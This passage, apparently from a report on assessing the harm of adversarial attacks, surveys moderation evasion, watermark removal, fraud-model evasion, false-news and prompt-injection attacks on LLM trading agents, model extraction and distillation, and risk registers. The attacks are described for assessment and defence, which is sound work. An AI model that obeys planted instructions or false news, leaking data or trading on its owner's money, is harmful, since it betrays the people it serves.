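Later work made the alterations more efficient. In 2023, Chang, Gao and colleagues published *TextGuise*, a method that replaces selected words and queries the target to choose the best replacements. It could achieve a success rate above 80% across five datasets while keeping the amount of change within a limit of 0.2. The method was built for text classification in general, so that figure is only weak evidence about moderation systems.

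Success rates for altered text can also be too high because the alterations sometimes destroy the message. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) collected 940,000 altered toxic texts from more than 20 attack methods. Many were invalid, and only 264,000, or 28%, were kept after quality checks by models and people. The remaining texts still transferred to moderation models and services, and training on them made two toxicity detectors more robust.

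In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) defined a successful attack partly by whether people could read the harmful message. Their attack places the message inside harmless text and uses spacing, emphasis and layout to make it stand out to a person. Moderation models mostly process text as a sequence of tokens, so they can lose what the layout conveys. The researchers first ran a two-round user study to find out which layouts people could read, then tried some of the readable ones on each moderation system and kept one that worked.

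Across 13 widely used systems, including commercial services, people recognised over 86% of the harmful messages, while the systems detected fewer than 1%. The attack is query-based but needs only three queries per message, so a platform that closes accounts after three rejected posts might not stop it. The attacker doesn't have to repeat the user study for a new target, so most of the costly preparation carries over. However, layouts that rely on colour or highlighting won't work on a forum that accepts only plain text.

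The estimate of reach should also account for how many viewers understand the disguised message. If 86% do, 600,000 views lead to about 516,000 readings. Adjusting a filter to catch more of these messages may also make it block more harmless posts. On a platform with a million harmless posts a day, a rise in the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would increase the number of wrongly blocked posts from 1,000 to 5,000 a day. The people who wrote them also suffer social harm, which an assessor who counts only missed abuse will overlook.

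### Watermarks that an attacker removes without seeing the detector

Some companies add an invisible watermark to the images their AI generates, so that a detector can later identify where an image came from. An attacker who removes the watermark can present the image as a genuine photo. *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who can't query the detector, because the company shares it only with trusted customers.

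The watermark is a string of bits. An encoder hides it in the image, and a decoder reads it back. With 30 bits and a strict limit on false alarms, the detector flags an image if more than 83% of the bits it reads match the watermark, which means at least 26. It also flags an image if at most four match, because an attacker who reversed every bit would leave an equally recognisable pattern. If the bits read from an unmarked photo match at random, the chance of a false alarm is

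$$\frac{2}{2^{30}}\sum_{k=26}^{30}\binom{30}{k} \approx 0.00006.$$

A site that checks 10 million genuine photos would label about 600 of them as AI-generated, which could damage the reputations of the people who took them. To evade the detector, an attacker has to change between 5 and 25 of the 30 bits.

Hu and colleagues trained up to 100 watermarking models of their own as surrogates, using images from a different generator than those used for the target. They then searched for one alteration that changed the watermark every surrogate decoder extracted. Averaging separate alterations made for each surrogate failed because it destroyed the patterns that made each one work.

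The joint search was much more effective. With 100 surrogates, at least 85% of images evaded each target in the main test. Longer watermarks were harder to remove. Against one type of network, reaching 85% evasion took 40 surrogates and a change of 8% of the pixel range for a 30-bit watermark, but 100 surrogates and a change of 15% for a 64-bit one. Both changes are larger than the 6% that Nie and colleagues allowed, although the altered images were still close to the originals on a standard measure of similarity.

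Most earlier transfer attacks never evaded the same detectors, and Hu and colleagues argue that these failures made watermarks look safer than they were. Their own attack takes little compute. They report 6.5 hours of one-time training and about three minutes per image on one graphics card. Removing the watermarks from 10,000 images would take about three weeks on that card.

#### What the tested schemes withstood

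In a broader test with 100 surrogates, more than 77% of images evaded the detector for each of five watermarking methods. Two of these methods have a mathematical guarantee that the watermark survives any change up to a certain size, but the attack made larger changes than the guarantee covers. The surrogates came from two methods, HiDDeN and StegaStamp, and four of the five targets were those methods or strengthened versions of them. The test therefore provides less evidence about unfamiliar schemes than a test on five unrelated methods would. The attack also worked on an older, hand-designed scheme used with the Stable Diffusion image generator, but it needed more surrogates.

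The newer schemes Tree-Ring, RingID and Gaussian Shading lost their watermarks under strong random noise far more often than a HiDDeN model did, so an attacker might not need surrogates to defeat them. Hu and colleagues say it is unclear whether their attack would work on an entirely new method, and suggest that companies develop such methods and keep them secret. They did not test SynthID, Google's watermark, so their rates don't measure its resistance.

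Some detectors look for traces of AI generation instead of an embedded watermark. These detectors are classifiers, so an assessor can test them with altered images, just as they would test the marketplace's photo filter.

#### What a missing watermark tells a viewer

The harm to public trust depends on how people use the detector. Suppose a news editor receives 1,000 images, of which 800 are genuine photos and 200 come from a generator that watermarks every image it makes. If nobody attacks the watermark, every unmarked image is genuine. If everyone who sends a generated image uses an attack that works 77% of the time, 154 generated images lose their watermark, and 16% of the unmarked images are fake. If only one sender in ten uses the attack, about 2% are fake.

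An editor who treats a missing watermark as proof that a photo is real could publish AI-generated images whose watermarks have been removed. Editors will be harder to mislead if they treat it as a minor clue and phone the photographer. Viewers who hear that attackers can remove watermarks may also start to doubt real photos, a harm that attack success rates don't measure.

### How much disinformation needs an attack

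It is unclear how much disinformation depends on attacks like these. Hu and colleagues name disinformation as a possible use of their method, but this is part of their threat model, and they did not observe what propagandists do. Even when a filter fails a test on prepared images, the test doesn't measure how often anyone attacks the filter.

Propagandists also have easier options. According to Hu and colleagues, users of Stable Diffusion choose whether to turn its watermark on, so a propagandist can leave it off. Another option is to put a false caption on a genuine photo, which has no watermark to remove and may contain nothing an image filter would reject. The assessor should count an attack's reach as additional harm only where these simpler methods would have failed.

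A platform could estimate the share of altered items by checking a random sample of posts that its filter missed and users later reported. Staff could look for the originals, which are often already online. Altered items should be much more common among these posts than among violating posts in general. In the earlier example with 1% of items altered, nine of the roughly 59 missed items, or about 15%, are altered. The estimate would be a minimum, because users don't report every missed post and staff won't recognise every alteration.

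### Errors that fall more heavily on one group

An attack can harm one group more than another even when the attacker has no interest in either. In the second part of their 2022 study of cloud services, Mao and colleagues altered photos of 100 male and 100 female faces and sent them to services that guess gender. Google's service didn't offer this function. The rates below are averages over all the settings with ResNet surrogates.

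| Service | Altered male faces misclassified | Altered female faces misclassified | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 11.7% | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| Alibaba | 4.9% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| AWS | 3.6% | 2.8% | 3.2% |

The attacks caused more errors on male faces on Baidu, but more on female faces on Alibaba. The average does not show this difference and can mislead an assessor about the total number of errors. If attackers altered 1,000 photos, 900 of them of women, Baidu's service would misclassify about 74 at these rates and Alibaba's about 79, although Baidu has the higher average. Mao and colleagues discourage readers from ranking the services by these results, but the example shows that an assessor needs the error rate for each group and each group's share of the people affected.

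The gap also depends on the attack. A simple one-step method raised the error rate by 9.2 percentage points for female faces and 7.0 for male faces, compared with the study's baseline method. A service with similar error rates for both groups under one attack may therefore have a larger gap under another.

The figures don't prove that the services themselves were biased. The researchers altered the same 200 faces in many ways, so the results depend on a small number of people. If a service tended to fail on the same faces under every setting, a gap of five points between two groups of 100 could be due to chance. As in the object task, the rates also include any photos that a service would have misclassified without alteration, so an assessor needs a separate baseline error rate for each group. And because the researchers sorted everyone into two categories, the study can't measure the harm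 to people who fit neither.

Which error matters more depends on how a company uses the labels. Suppose a taxi app lets women ask for a female driver and checks drivers' selfies with a gender classifier. If a man alters his selfie so that the model labels him female, passengers may be in physical danger. If somebody else tampers with a woman's photo and the model labels her male, she loses work. Adding the two errors together would be meaningless because the harms are so different.

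### People who alter images to protect themselves

Some people use the same techniques defensively. An artist may alter pictures before publishing them so that a model trained on them doesn't learn to imitate the artist's style. Someone else may alter holiday photos so that a face-recognition system can't match them. Neither knows which model will process the images, so they have to prepare the alterations on a surrogate model and hope the effect transfers. In these cases a high success rate means less harm, and an assessor who treats every altered image as hostile will count these people as attackers.

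People who alter their photos to protect them from AI models are in a weaker position than ordinary attackers in one important way. A seller who wants to list a knife has to fool one classifier once, but a protected photo has to fool every model that processes it for as long as copies exist. The person can't change copies that others have already downloaded, while a model's operator can retrain the model or train it on altered images. Raff and colleagues recommend retraining partly because it makes attacks prepared in advance stop working, and it could do the same to a protected photo. Most of the defences in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues stopped a strong targeted attack almost completely, so an operator may be able to overcome protection that works well on undefended models.

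The number of photos also matters. If each of a person's 40 photos has an independent 95% chance of staying protected, the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%. A stalker may need only one clear match, and a photo that the person published before using any protection could also provide it.

The usual measure of success can also overstate protection. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, a description could count as a success even if it kept details of the original. The researchers altered a picture of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field. Most of the 19 models whose answers they printed mentioned sheep, but five also mentioned Yamaha, the name on the boat. That would satisfy an attacker who only wanted the model to report sheep, but not someone trying to hide the boat's make. A test of protection should therefore count the original details that the model still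 reports.

Even protection that a determined person can undo may be useful against bulk collection. Purification methods try to clean adversarial alterations out of an image, and one that Hu and colleagues used for comparison took about nine seconds per picture. If such a method could remove the protection from an artist's pictures, cleaning 500 of them would take about 75 minutes on one graphics card, which would hardly deter someone who wanted to copy that artist. Cleaning a million pictures from many artists would take more than three months on the same card, and a company collecting images in bulk might skip the protected ones instead. The protection does less for a person hiding from a violent former partner, because the partner has only a few photos to clean. It could do harm if the person hiding trusts it and publishes photos they would otherwise have kept private.

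## Assessing financial harm

An assessor can add up financial losses, unlike the harms from leaked diagnoses or wrongly blocked posts. The difficulty is counting each loss only once and assigning it to whoever bears it.

Suppose a gang copies the face-matching model that a bank rents, uses the copy to prepare selfies that deceive the bank's system, and opens accounts in other people's names. The bank or its customers lose the money that the gang takes. The supplier loses part of the value of its model if the gang sells the copy. Both companies also pay people to investigate and repair the damage, and they would pay some of this even if the gang had taken nothing. If the bank refunds a customer for stolen money, the loss moves from the customer to the bank, so the assessor should not count it twice.

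### Fraud and credit models

Banks use models to decide which payments to block and which loans to grant. These models read tabular data, meaning records with named fields such as amount, time and income. A fraudster with a stolen card has much less freedom to change this data than someone altering a photo, who can change each pixel independently.

| Field in a payment record | What the fraudster can do |
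|---|---|
| Amount | Choose it, though a smaller amount brings in less |
| Time and shop | Choose them |
| Average spending over the past month | Shift it slowly by making more payments |
| Age of the account | Nothing |
| Amount divided by average spending | Nothing directly, because the bank calculates it |

A test that lets the attacker edit every field will include records that could never reach the model, such as one whose ratio contradicts its amount. We can roughly gauge how much this matters with the first-order estimate used earlier for photos, counting only the gradient entries for fields the attacker controls. If a model has 20 equally influential fields and the fraudster controls four, a change of a given size has $\sqrt{4/20}$, or about 45%, of the effect it would have if the fraudster controlled all 20.

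That estimate assumes a small change to an existing record. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a paper on attacks against credit card fraud detection, notes that card fraudsters can choose the values of their fields freely and don't have to stay close to an original payment, so their main constraint is profit. If a \$2,000 payment gets through 5% of the time and a \$200 payment 80% of the time, the large payment brings in \$100 on average and the small one \$160. The small payment succeeds 16 times as often, but the bank's average loss per attempt is only 1.6 times as high. An assessor should therefore weight successes by the amount stolen.

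Fraudsters also need a model to practise on. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes three attackers that Carminati and colleagues studied in their 2020 work on evading bank fraud detection. The white-box attacker knew everything. The gray-box attacker knew which features the model used and had a dataset similar to the bank's. The black-box attacker had the similar dataset and the card's previous transactions, but didn't know the detection system or its training data. The researchers prepared the attacks against a separate surrogate model, which they called an oracle.

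Even a black-box attacker who uses a surrogate model is assumed to know a lot. *FRAUD-RLA* argues that surrogate attacks are extremely hard to apply to card fraud, because they generally need records labelled as fraudulent or genuine, which outsiders can seldom get. This objection is weaker for a gang that has an accomplice at another bank or has bought leaked records. The assessor could treat such a gang as a separate threat and test its attack with data it could realistically obtain, rather than assuming that every fraudster has the same data.

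Newer research has made such tests easier to run. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) compares more than 200 models across five scenarios in finance, healthcare and security, using an attack that combines gradients with trial-and-error search. It also covers seven defences adapted from image recognition. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a transfer attack, which trains a small network to imitate each target's probabilities, uses that network to prepare altered records, and then sends them to the target. The attack keeps every field within the range seen in the data but omits the full procedure for making fields consistent with one another, so some altered records may be impossible in practice. It also needs the target's probabilities, but a declined cardholder usually sees only that the payment failed.

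When a credit model wrongly approves a loan, the lender loses money only if the borrower fails to repay it. Suppose 100 applicants deceive the model and each receive a \$10,000 loan. If 70 repay in full and 30 repay nothing, the lender loses \$300,000, less the interest it earns from the 70 who repaid. Counting all 100 loans as losses would put the loss at \$1 million.

### Frauds that get past a face check

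A bank that discovers accounts in stolen names may blame its face-matching model even when the model answered correctly. The fraudster could have used any of several methods, and a person can often tell which one by looking at the stored pictures.

| What the fraudster submits | What a person sees in the two pictures | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Their own selfie and a forged document with their own photo | The same person | The document check |
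| A recording of the victim, played to the camera | The same person | The test for a live person |
| Their own selfie, altered on a surrogate model | Two different people | The face-matching model |

Only the altered selfie is a transferred attack. A face-matching model that resisted every such attack would still accept the forgery and the recording, because the faces in them match. The sorting isn't perfect. An artificial face that blends both people could fool the reviewer too, and an ordinary matching error also involves two different people.

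Researchers have shown in the laboratory that transferred impersonation is possible. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a 2025 method that generates realistic faces from a written description. The faces are meant to pass as somebody else's when checked by face-recognition models that were not used to create them. Apruzzese and colleagues searched reported AI incidents and found no theft committed this way.

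The bank's own records are a better guide. If it reviews 40 past frauds and finds that 25 used forged documents, 13 used recordings and two used pairs of faces belonging to different people, transferred attacks explain at most those two. That would justify a small estimate of current losses from transferred attacks, but not of future losses if somebody starts selling a tool for making them.

### Expected loss and the attacker's profit

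Suppose fraudsters make 2,000 attempts a year against the bank whose threat model appeared earlier. If 5% succeed and each success costs the bank \$4,000, the expected annual loss is

$$2{,}000 \times 0.05 \times \$4{,}000 = \$400{,}000.$$

If each attempt costs the attacker \$50 and a success brings in the full \$4,000, a 5% success rate gives an expected gain of $0.05 \times \$4{,}000 - \$50 = \$150$ per attempt, so repeating the attack is profitable.

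Now suppose the bank adds a second check that only one in five otherwise successful attempts survives.

| | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 5% | 1% |
| Bank's expected annual loss | \$400,000 | \$80,000 |
| Attacker's expected gain per attempt | \$150 | −\$10 |

The attacker breaks even at a success rate of 1.25%, since 1.25% of \$4,000 is \$50. The second check pushes the rate below this point, so a gang seeking profit should stop. The \$80,000 figure assumes that it continues at a loss. If it stops, the bank loses less, unless the gang switches to a cheaper method, such as paying people to hand over their accounts.

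The gang may also keep less than the bank loses. If moving the money costs the gang half of each theft, it gains \$2,000 per success and its break-even rate doubles to 2.5%. The bank still loses \$4,000 per success, so the assessor needs separate figures for the gang's gain and the bank's loss.

A small test can't show whether the attack is profitable. If 10 of 200 test attempts beat the first check, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 2.7% to 9%, and the expected loss from about \$220,000 to \$720,000. If two of 200 beat both checks, the interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%, which includes the break-even rate of 1.25%. If the observed rate stayed at 1%, the tester would need about 7,600 attempts to bring the upper end down to 1.25%. The bank should therefore not assume that the second check makes the attack unprofitable just because the best estimate is slightly below break-even.

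### What reuse does to the sum

The \$50 per attempt covers stolen documents and preparation. Suppose a stolen document costs \$30 and allows three attempts, or \$10 per attempt. If the gang also spends \$80,000 once on building surrogates and a method for altering selfies, and makes 2,000 attempts, preparation adds \$40 per attempt.

If other companies use the same supplier's model, the gang can spread the preparation over attempts against all of them.

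| Attempts that share the preparation | Cost per attempt | Break-even success rate | Gain per attempt at 1% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | \$50 | 1.25% | −\$10 |
| 4,000 | \$30 | 0.75% | \$10 |
| 8,000 | \$20 | 0.5% | \$20 |

With the second check in place, the attack becomes profitable once the gang expects to make more than about 2,670 attempts, even if the bank's own system stays the same.

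The same second check could deter a new gang but not one that prepared its attack before the bank installed the check. A gang that has already spent the \$80,000 can't recover it by stopping, so it compares only the remaining \$10 per attempt with the \$40 it expects to bring in. It will continue until the success rate falls below 0.25%.

The gang can reuse its surrogates and its method, but it needs a new picture for each victim because the selfie must match that person. An update to the supplier's model may also end the attack early. If the gang planned 8,000 attempts but an update stops it after 2,000, its cost per attempt rises from \$20 to \$50.

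### False news and trading models

A false news story can be easier to reuse, since one post may reach every trading program that reads the same feed. In 2013, attackers hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 index of US shares lost an estimated \$136 billion in value within three minutes. That figure measures a temporary fall in market value, not the attackers' gains, and the attackers needed a trusted account to cause it.

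Early research on automated trading attacked price data rather than news headlines. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes a single alteration that an attacker could add to price data they had not seen before, without knowing the trading model. The researchers tested it on three prediction models. An attacker can prepare the alteration once and use it many times, but they have to control the data stream, which can take much more access than changing a headline.

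*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) measures how much money a trading system would lose if someone tampered with its headlines on a single day. The paper tests two attacks in a 14-month simulation of a system that combines a price forecast with a language model's reading of the news. The attacker knows one stock that the system trades but has no access to its models. The first attack replaces letters in a company's name with identical-looking characters, so that the system fails to link the story to the company. The second adds text that is invisible to human readers but visible to the language model.

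The language model, FinBERT, misread 99% of the headlines with replaced letters and 67% of those with hidden text. Yet the system's total return fell by only about 3.5% on average, so a system that would have earned \$200,000 would instead have earned about \$193,000. In the worst case, annual returns fell by 17.7 percentage points. Since the system usually remained profitable, its owners might never notice the loss.

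Success rates against the language model alone can't provide an estimate of financial harm. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks using natural-sounding altered text succeeded 93.4% of the time against financial language models. An assessor would still have to find out how much weight a trading system gives the text, how much the system buys, and how the price then moves.

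#### Agents that trade on the news

Wang and Saxena studied language-model agents that place trades themselves. Their attacker could only post in public and had no access to the agent. They gave an agent based on GPT-4o-mini information on 15 US stocks, with invented news mixed in. They counted an attack as successful if it changed whether the agent bought, sold or held, or how many shares it traded.

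Invented news and market signals succeeded 62% of the time on average, compared with 14% for injected commands that tried to override the agent's instructions. Two short templates worked on all 15 stocks. The agent was instructed to act on news, so a false story didn't need to override its instructions. An assessor who tested only prompt injection would have missed most of this risk.

Success depended heavily on how the claim was presented. In one test, removing the named source or the urgent wording cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. A story about one company changed decisions about another only 7% of the time, so an attacker has to write a separate post for each stock. This is a small obstacle because each post costs less than a cent.

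The attacks also carried over to other models. The researchers mixed the 12 event stories that had worked best on their main agent into the news given to four models from three companies. The models changed their decisions in 46% to 72% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had appeared immune when the same stories were marked as adversarial, but it changed its decision in 46% of trials when they appeared as ordinary headlines. Tests that label the attack can therefore underestimate a model's vulnerability to real attacks, which would not be labeled.

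The attacks had a smaller financial effect than their success rates suggest. Each agent had \$10,000 of its owner's money and could borrow another \$10,000. One false story could force it to trade about \$16,000 of stock, so a post that reached 1,000 such agents could force \$16 million of trades. But the owner keeps any shares the agent is forced to buy, so the purchase price isn't lost. A single false story changed the average account's value by only \$30 or \$125, depending on the story's direction.

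In a simulated two-month campaign of false stories, repeated good news left owners \$1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock rose, but it also exposed them to larger falls along the way. Repeated bad news left them \$309 worse off on average. These results come from six stocks in one short period, so they are weak evidence of the average loss in other markets. They do show that an attacker can control a trade without controlling whether it makes money.

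Wang and Saxena estimate that an attacker who traded ahead of the agents might earn about \$10 per agent, or \$10,000 from 1,000 agents. They did not measure this profit, and earning it requires capital and a broker, which the attacker they model lacks. The estimate could be too low for large groups, because many orders within a few seconds can move the price disproportionately.

The design of the trading system also affects the result. The success rate was 9% when several analyst agents reported to one decision-maker and 74% when the agents debated with one another. Wang and Saxena note that *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) tested four ways of connecting agents and concluded that none was inherently robust. An owner who adds agents should therefore measure the effect instead of assuming that the agents will catch each other's mistakes.

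### The value of a copied model

In model extraction, the owner loses the profit they would have made from customers who leave or never sign up because of the copy. This loss is harder to estimate than money taken from an account. The cost of building the model is a poor measure of it because the owner still has the model. The amount the attacker saves by copying is also a poor measure because it may be larger or smaller than the owner's loss.

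Suppose a company spent \$10 million on a model and earns \$30 a month from each customer. If a cheaper copy draws away 500 customers for a year, the company loses \$180,000 in revenue. If the attacker keeps the copy for private use and would never have bought the original service, the direct loss could be close to zero.

A copy can still cause harm when an attacker uses it as a surrogate. If copying doubles the cosine between the surrogate's and the target's gradients, from 0.3 in the earlier example to 0.6, the attacker can make the target fail with a change half as large. The attacker can use this smaller change, which is harder to notice, or keep the original size and succeed more often. An assessor should include this effect in the success rate for fraud. Adding it to the value of the copy as well would count the same stolen money twice.

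*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) distinguishes copies that match the original's performance on some kind of task from copies that match its answers on every input. A rival selling a cheaper service needs only the first kind, but someone preparing attacks benefits more from the second, because a model can be as accurate as the target and still make different mistakes.

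#### One layer for a few dollars

Carlini and colleagues also showed that outsiders could recover actual weights from commercial language models. The last layer of such a model turns a list of $h$ internal numbers, $g$, into a score for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z = Wg.$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights with $l$ rows and $h$ columns, and $l$ is much larger than $h$. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same $h$ patterns. In a toy model with two internal numbers and five tokens, two suitable lists of scores are enough to find both patterns, and every later list is a combination of them. An attacker can learn $h$ for a real model by collecting more than $h$ lists and counting the independent patterns, and $h$ often indicates roughly how large the model is. The attacker can also recover $W$ from the patterns, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

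Commercial interfaces did not return full lists of scores, but some let users raise or lower the chance of particular tokens and see the probabilities of the most likely ones. The researchers reconstructed the full lists from many such answers. OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed the sizes the researchers recovered.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding $h$ | Cost of recovering the whole layer |
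|---|---|---|
| ada | \$1 | \$4 |
| babbage | \$2 | \$12 |
| babbage-002 | \$2 | \$12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | \$200 | \$2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | \$800 | \$8,000 (estimate) |

The attack recovered the whole layer only for the first two models. Even the cheapest of these runs could take millions of queries, so the attack is suited to services that sell access in bulk.

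The \$12 cost makes the attack look more damaging than it was, because it recovered only one layer of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing this layer and no obvious way to extend the method to the rest of the model. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The experiment matters because it disproved the assumption that a hosted model's weights stay entirely secret.

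#### What developers said about copying in 2026

Most commercial copying targets a model's abilities rather than its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but the terms of service of some US developers forbid customers from using it to build a rival model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says resellers spread the requests over many accounts, and one network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once. If so, limits on individual accounts would do little to stop a determined copier.

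Later claims describe larger campaigns. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a letter to Congress in February, and Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that it accused Moonshot in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and greatly reduces its cost.

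All of these accusers have an interest in the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls that it already supported. The agencies belong to a government that is competing with China over AI. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound". Anthropic describes matching network addresses, account data and companies' product plans, but its post doesn't include the records an outsider would need to check the attributions. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse the same US developers of training on others' work without permission. That objection concerns fairness and doesn't refute the claims of copying.

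The number of exchanges doesn't measure financial loss, even if every count is right. Sixteen million short answers could be worth less than 100,000 carefully chosen ones, and the copier may have paid for them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that US officials estimate the copying costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. The figure comes from an unnamed person who described the officials' findings, and there is no published calculation behind it. An assessor could treat it as a reason to investigate lost sales, but shouldn't use it in a formula.

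Attackers may be able to copy a model without querying it themselves, by buying other people's conversations with it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this as harder to stop than direct attacks. The original users may have had legitimate accounts and used them normally, so the operator would have nothing suspicious to detect.

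### Response and repair

An operator pays to respond to an attack whether or not the attacker profits. It may have to investigate accounts, retrain a model, test the new version, and help customers whose software stops working. Those customers bear some of the cost.

Measures against copying can also burden legitimate users. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October 2026 that early results showed its new safeguards reduced the data copiers could collect by 90% to 99%. It also said that some developers had to update their software and that the safeguards could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. On a service with 100 million harmless requests a day, that could mean up to 100,000 wrongly blocked. Carlini and colleagues warn that removing the setting their attack relied on would also take it away from people with legitimate uses.

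The US agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. This may reduce the value of the copied data, but paying customers wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing why. The assessor should include the number of these customers and what the worse answers cost them.

Suppose the bank takes six hours to investigate each successful fraud and 15 minutes to review each failed attempt, and staff time costs \$60 an hour. With the first check alone, it spends \$36,000 on 100 successes and \$28,500 on 1,900 failures. With both checks, it spends \$7,200 on 20 successes and \$29,700 on 1,980 failures. The total falls 43%, from \$64,500 to \$36,900, while the money stolen falls 80%. If the bank also has to replace and retest its face-matching model for \$50,000, that repair costs more than a year of investigations and reviews with both checks.

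## Ranking the risks and choosing defences

Suppose the bank's assessors estimate that altered selfies cost about \$80,000 a year. They also find that hidden instructions could make the staff's email assistant send out customers' data, and that a rival could copy the credit model. One budget has to cover defences against all three, so the people who set priorities need to compare the risks without first putting a dollar value on a leaked home address.

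### A register for unlike harms

A risk register is a table with one row for each risk. With invented figures, the bank's might begin like this.

| Risk | Likelihood and evidence | Severity | People affected | Can anyone undo it? | What else fails with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered selfie opens an account in a victim's name | 0.3% to 3.6% of attempts; test of the whole check | \$4,000 per account, and weeks of trouble for the victim | 6 to 72 a year at 2,000 attempts | Mostly, by refund | Every firm that rents the same model |
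| Hidden instructions make the email assistant send out data | 1.6% to 5.6% of attempts; test with 300 messages | A disclosed address can put someone in physical danger | Up to 400 per mailbox | No | Every mailbox with this assistant |
| Outsider learns whose records trained the debt-advice model | Under about 1.3% of attempts; test on 300 records | Others learn that someone had debts | A few dozen | No | Nothing |
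| Rival copies the credit model | Unknown; staff judgement | \$100,000 in lost revenue | Nobody directly | Partly | Nothing, unless fraudsters get the copy |

The tests measure how often an attempt works, so the bank has to estimate separately how often people will try. It should expect more attempts at the email leak, because anyone can send an email, while testing for a debtor's record requires already having that record. The report should show the evidence next to the estimate so that readers don't give a guess the same weight as a test result.

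Many organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. A daily nuisance (5 × 1) then gets the same score as a rare event that kills somebody (1 × 5). The products also mean little because a severity of 4 is not measurably twice a severity of 2.

The bank can make more progress by comparing rows one column at a time. The email leak is at least as bad as the debt-advice leak in every column, so it ranks higher whatever the bank cares about most. The email leak is harder to compare with the selfie fraud, because the fraud takes money that the bank can refund, while the leak could expose more people to a harm that nobody can undo. No formula can settle which is worse, so the bank has to use its judgement. It might decide that irreversible harm to people comes first, and it should record who decided this and why, so that a reviewer can dispute the decision without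 repeating the tests.

The assessor should also rank the risks twice, once with the low end of each range and once with the high end. If the order stays the same, further testing won't change the bank's priorities. If the order changes, the bank knows which test is worth paying for.

### When many firms fail together

The last column of the register matters because averages don't show it. Suppose 50 banks each have a 2% chance per year that someone finds an attack that defeats their face check. If the banks use unrelated models and the discoveries are independent, an average of one bank's check fails per year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 50 rent the same model and one attack works everywhere, the average is still one per year, but all 50 fail together about once every 50 years.

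Each bank faces the same 2% either way. The difference matters to an insurer that covers all 50, to a victim whose name fraudsters use to open accounts at several banks in one week, and to the supplier, whose staff have to help every customer at once.

Real cases fall between these extremes, because banks add their own checks to the rented model. Firms with different suppliers may also share a weakness without knowing it, for example if their suppliers started from the same public model. The bank should therefore ask its supplier which public model it started from and how many firms use the result. Only the supplier or a regulator can add up the harm across all those firms.

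Sharing also has an advantage, since one repair protects all 50 banks. Until the repair arrives, each bank needs a fallback, such as having staff compare the faces for a few days.

### What incident records reveal about likelihood

Two public collections are the usual places to look for real attacks. MITRE ATLAS, run by the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues methods of attacking AI systems and illustrates them with case studies, some of real incidents and others of exercises by researchers. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI systems, most of which involved no attacker.

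Both help the assessor find gaps in a register. If ATLAS describes an attack on a system like the bank's and the register has no row for it, the assessor should add one or explain why it is missing. A case study of a real incident also shows that someone outside a laboratory thought the method was worth using.

Neither collection gives a rate, because nobody knows how many attempts or successes went unreported. A company that recognises an attack may keep quiet to protect its reputation, and a rise in reports may mean only that more people are reporting.

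An empty incident record therefore doesn't show that attacks are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues found no real incident caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database. If one in 100 such incidents reaches the database, the chance that none of 300 appears is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so an empty record is just compatible with 300 real incidents. If one in ten reached it, the limit would be about 30. Nobody knows the true share. Where the only evidence is a lack of public reports, the register should read "no public reports", not "low likelihood". The bank's own reviewed frauds are better evidence of what its attackers do.

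### Matching each defence to a route

A defence can work well and still do nothing about the risk at the top of the register.

| Defence | One input prepared elsewhere | Many trial queries | Copying the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on queries | No effect | Slows or stops it | Slows it |
| Detection of similar queries | No effect | Catches some, with false alarms | Little effect if the queries differ |
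| Labels without scores | No effect | Slows it | Slows it |
| Training against transferred attacks | Lowers success | Depends on the method | No effect |
| Independent second check | Lowers success | Lowers success | No effect |

The first three defences fail against a prepared input because the operator sees only one ordinary upload. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) still recommends using all such measures, then training the model against the attacks that remain.

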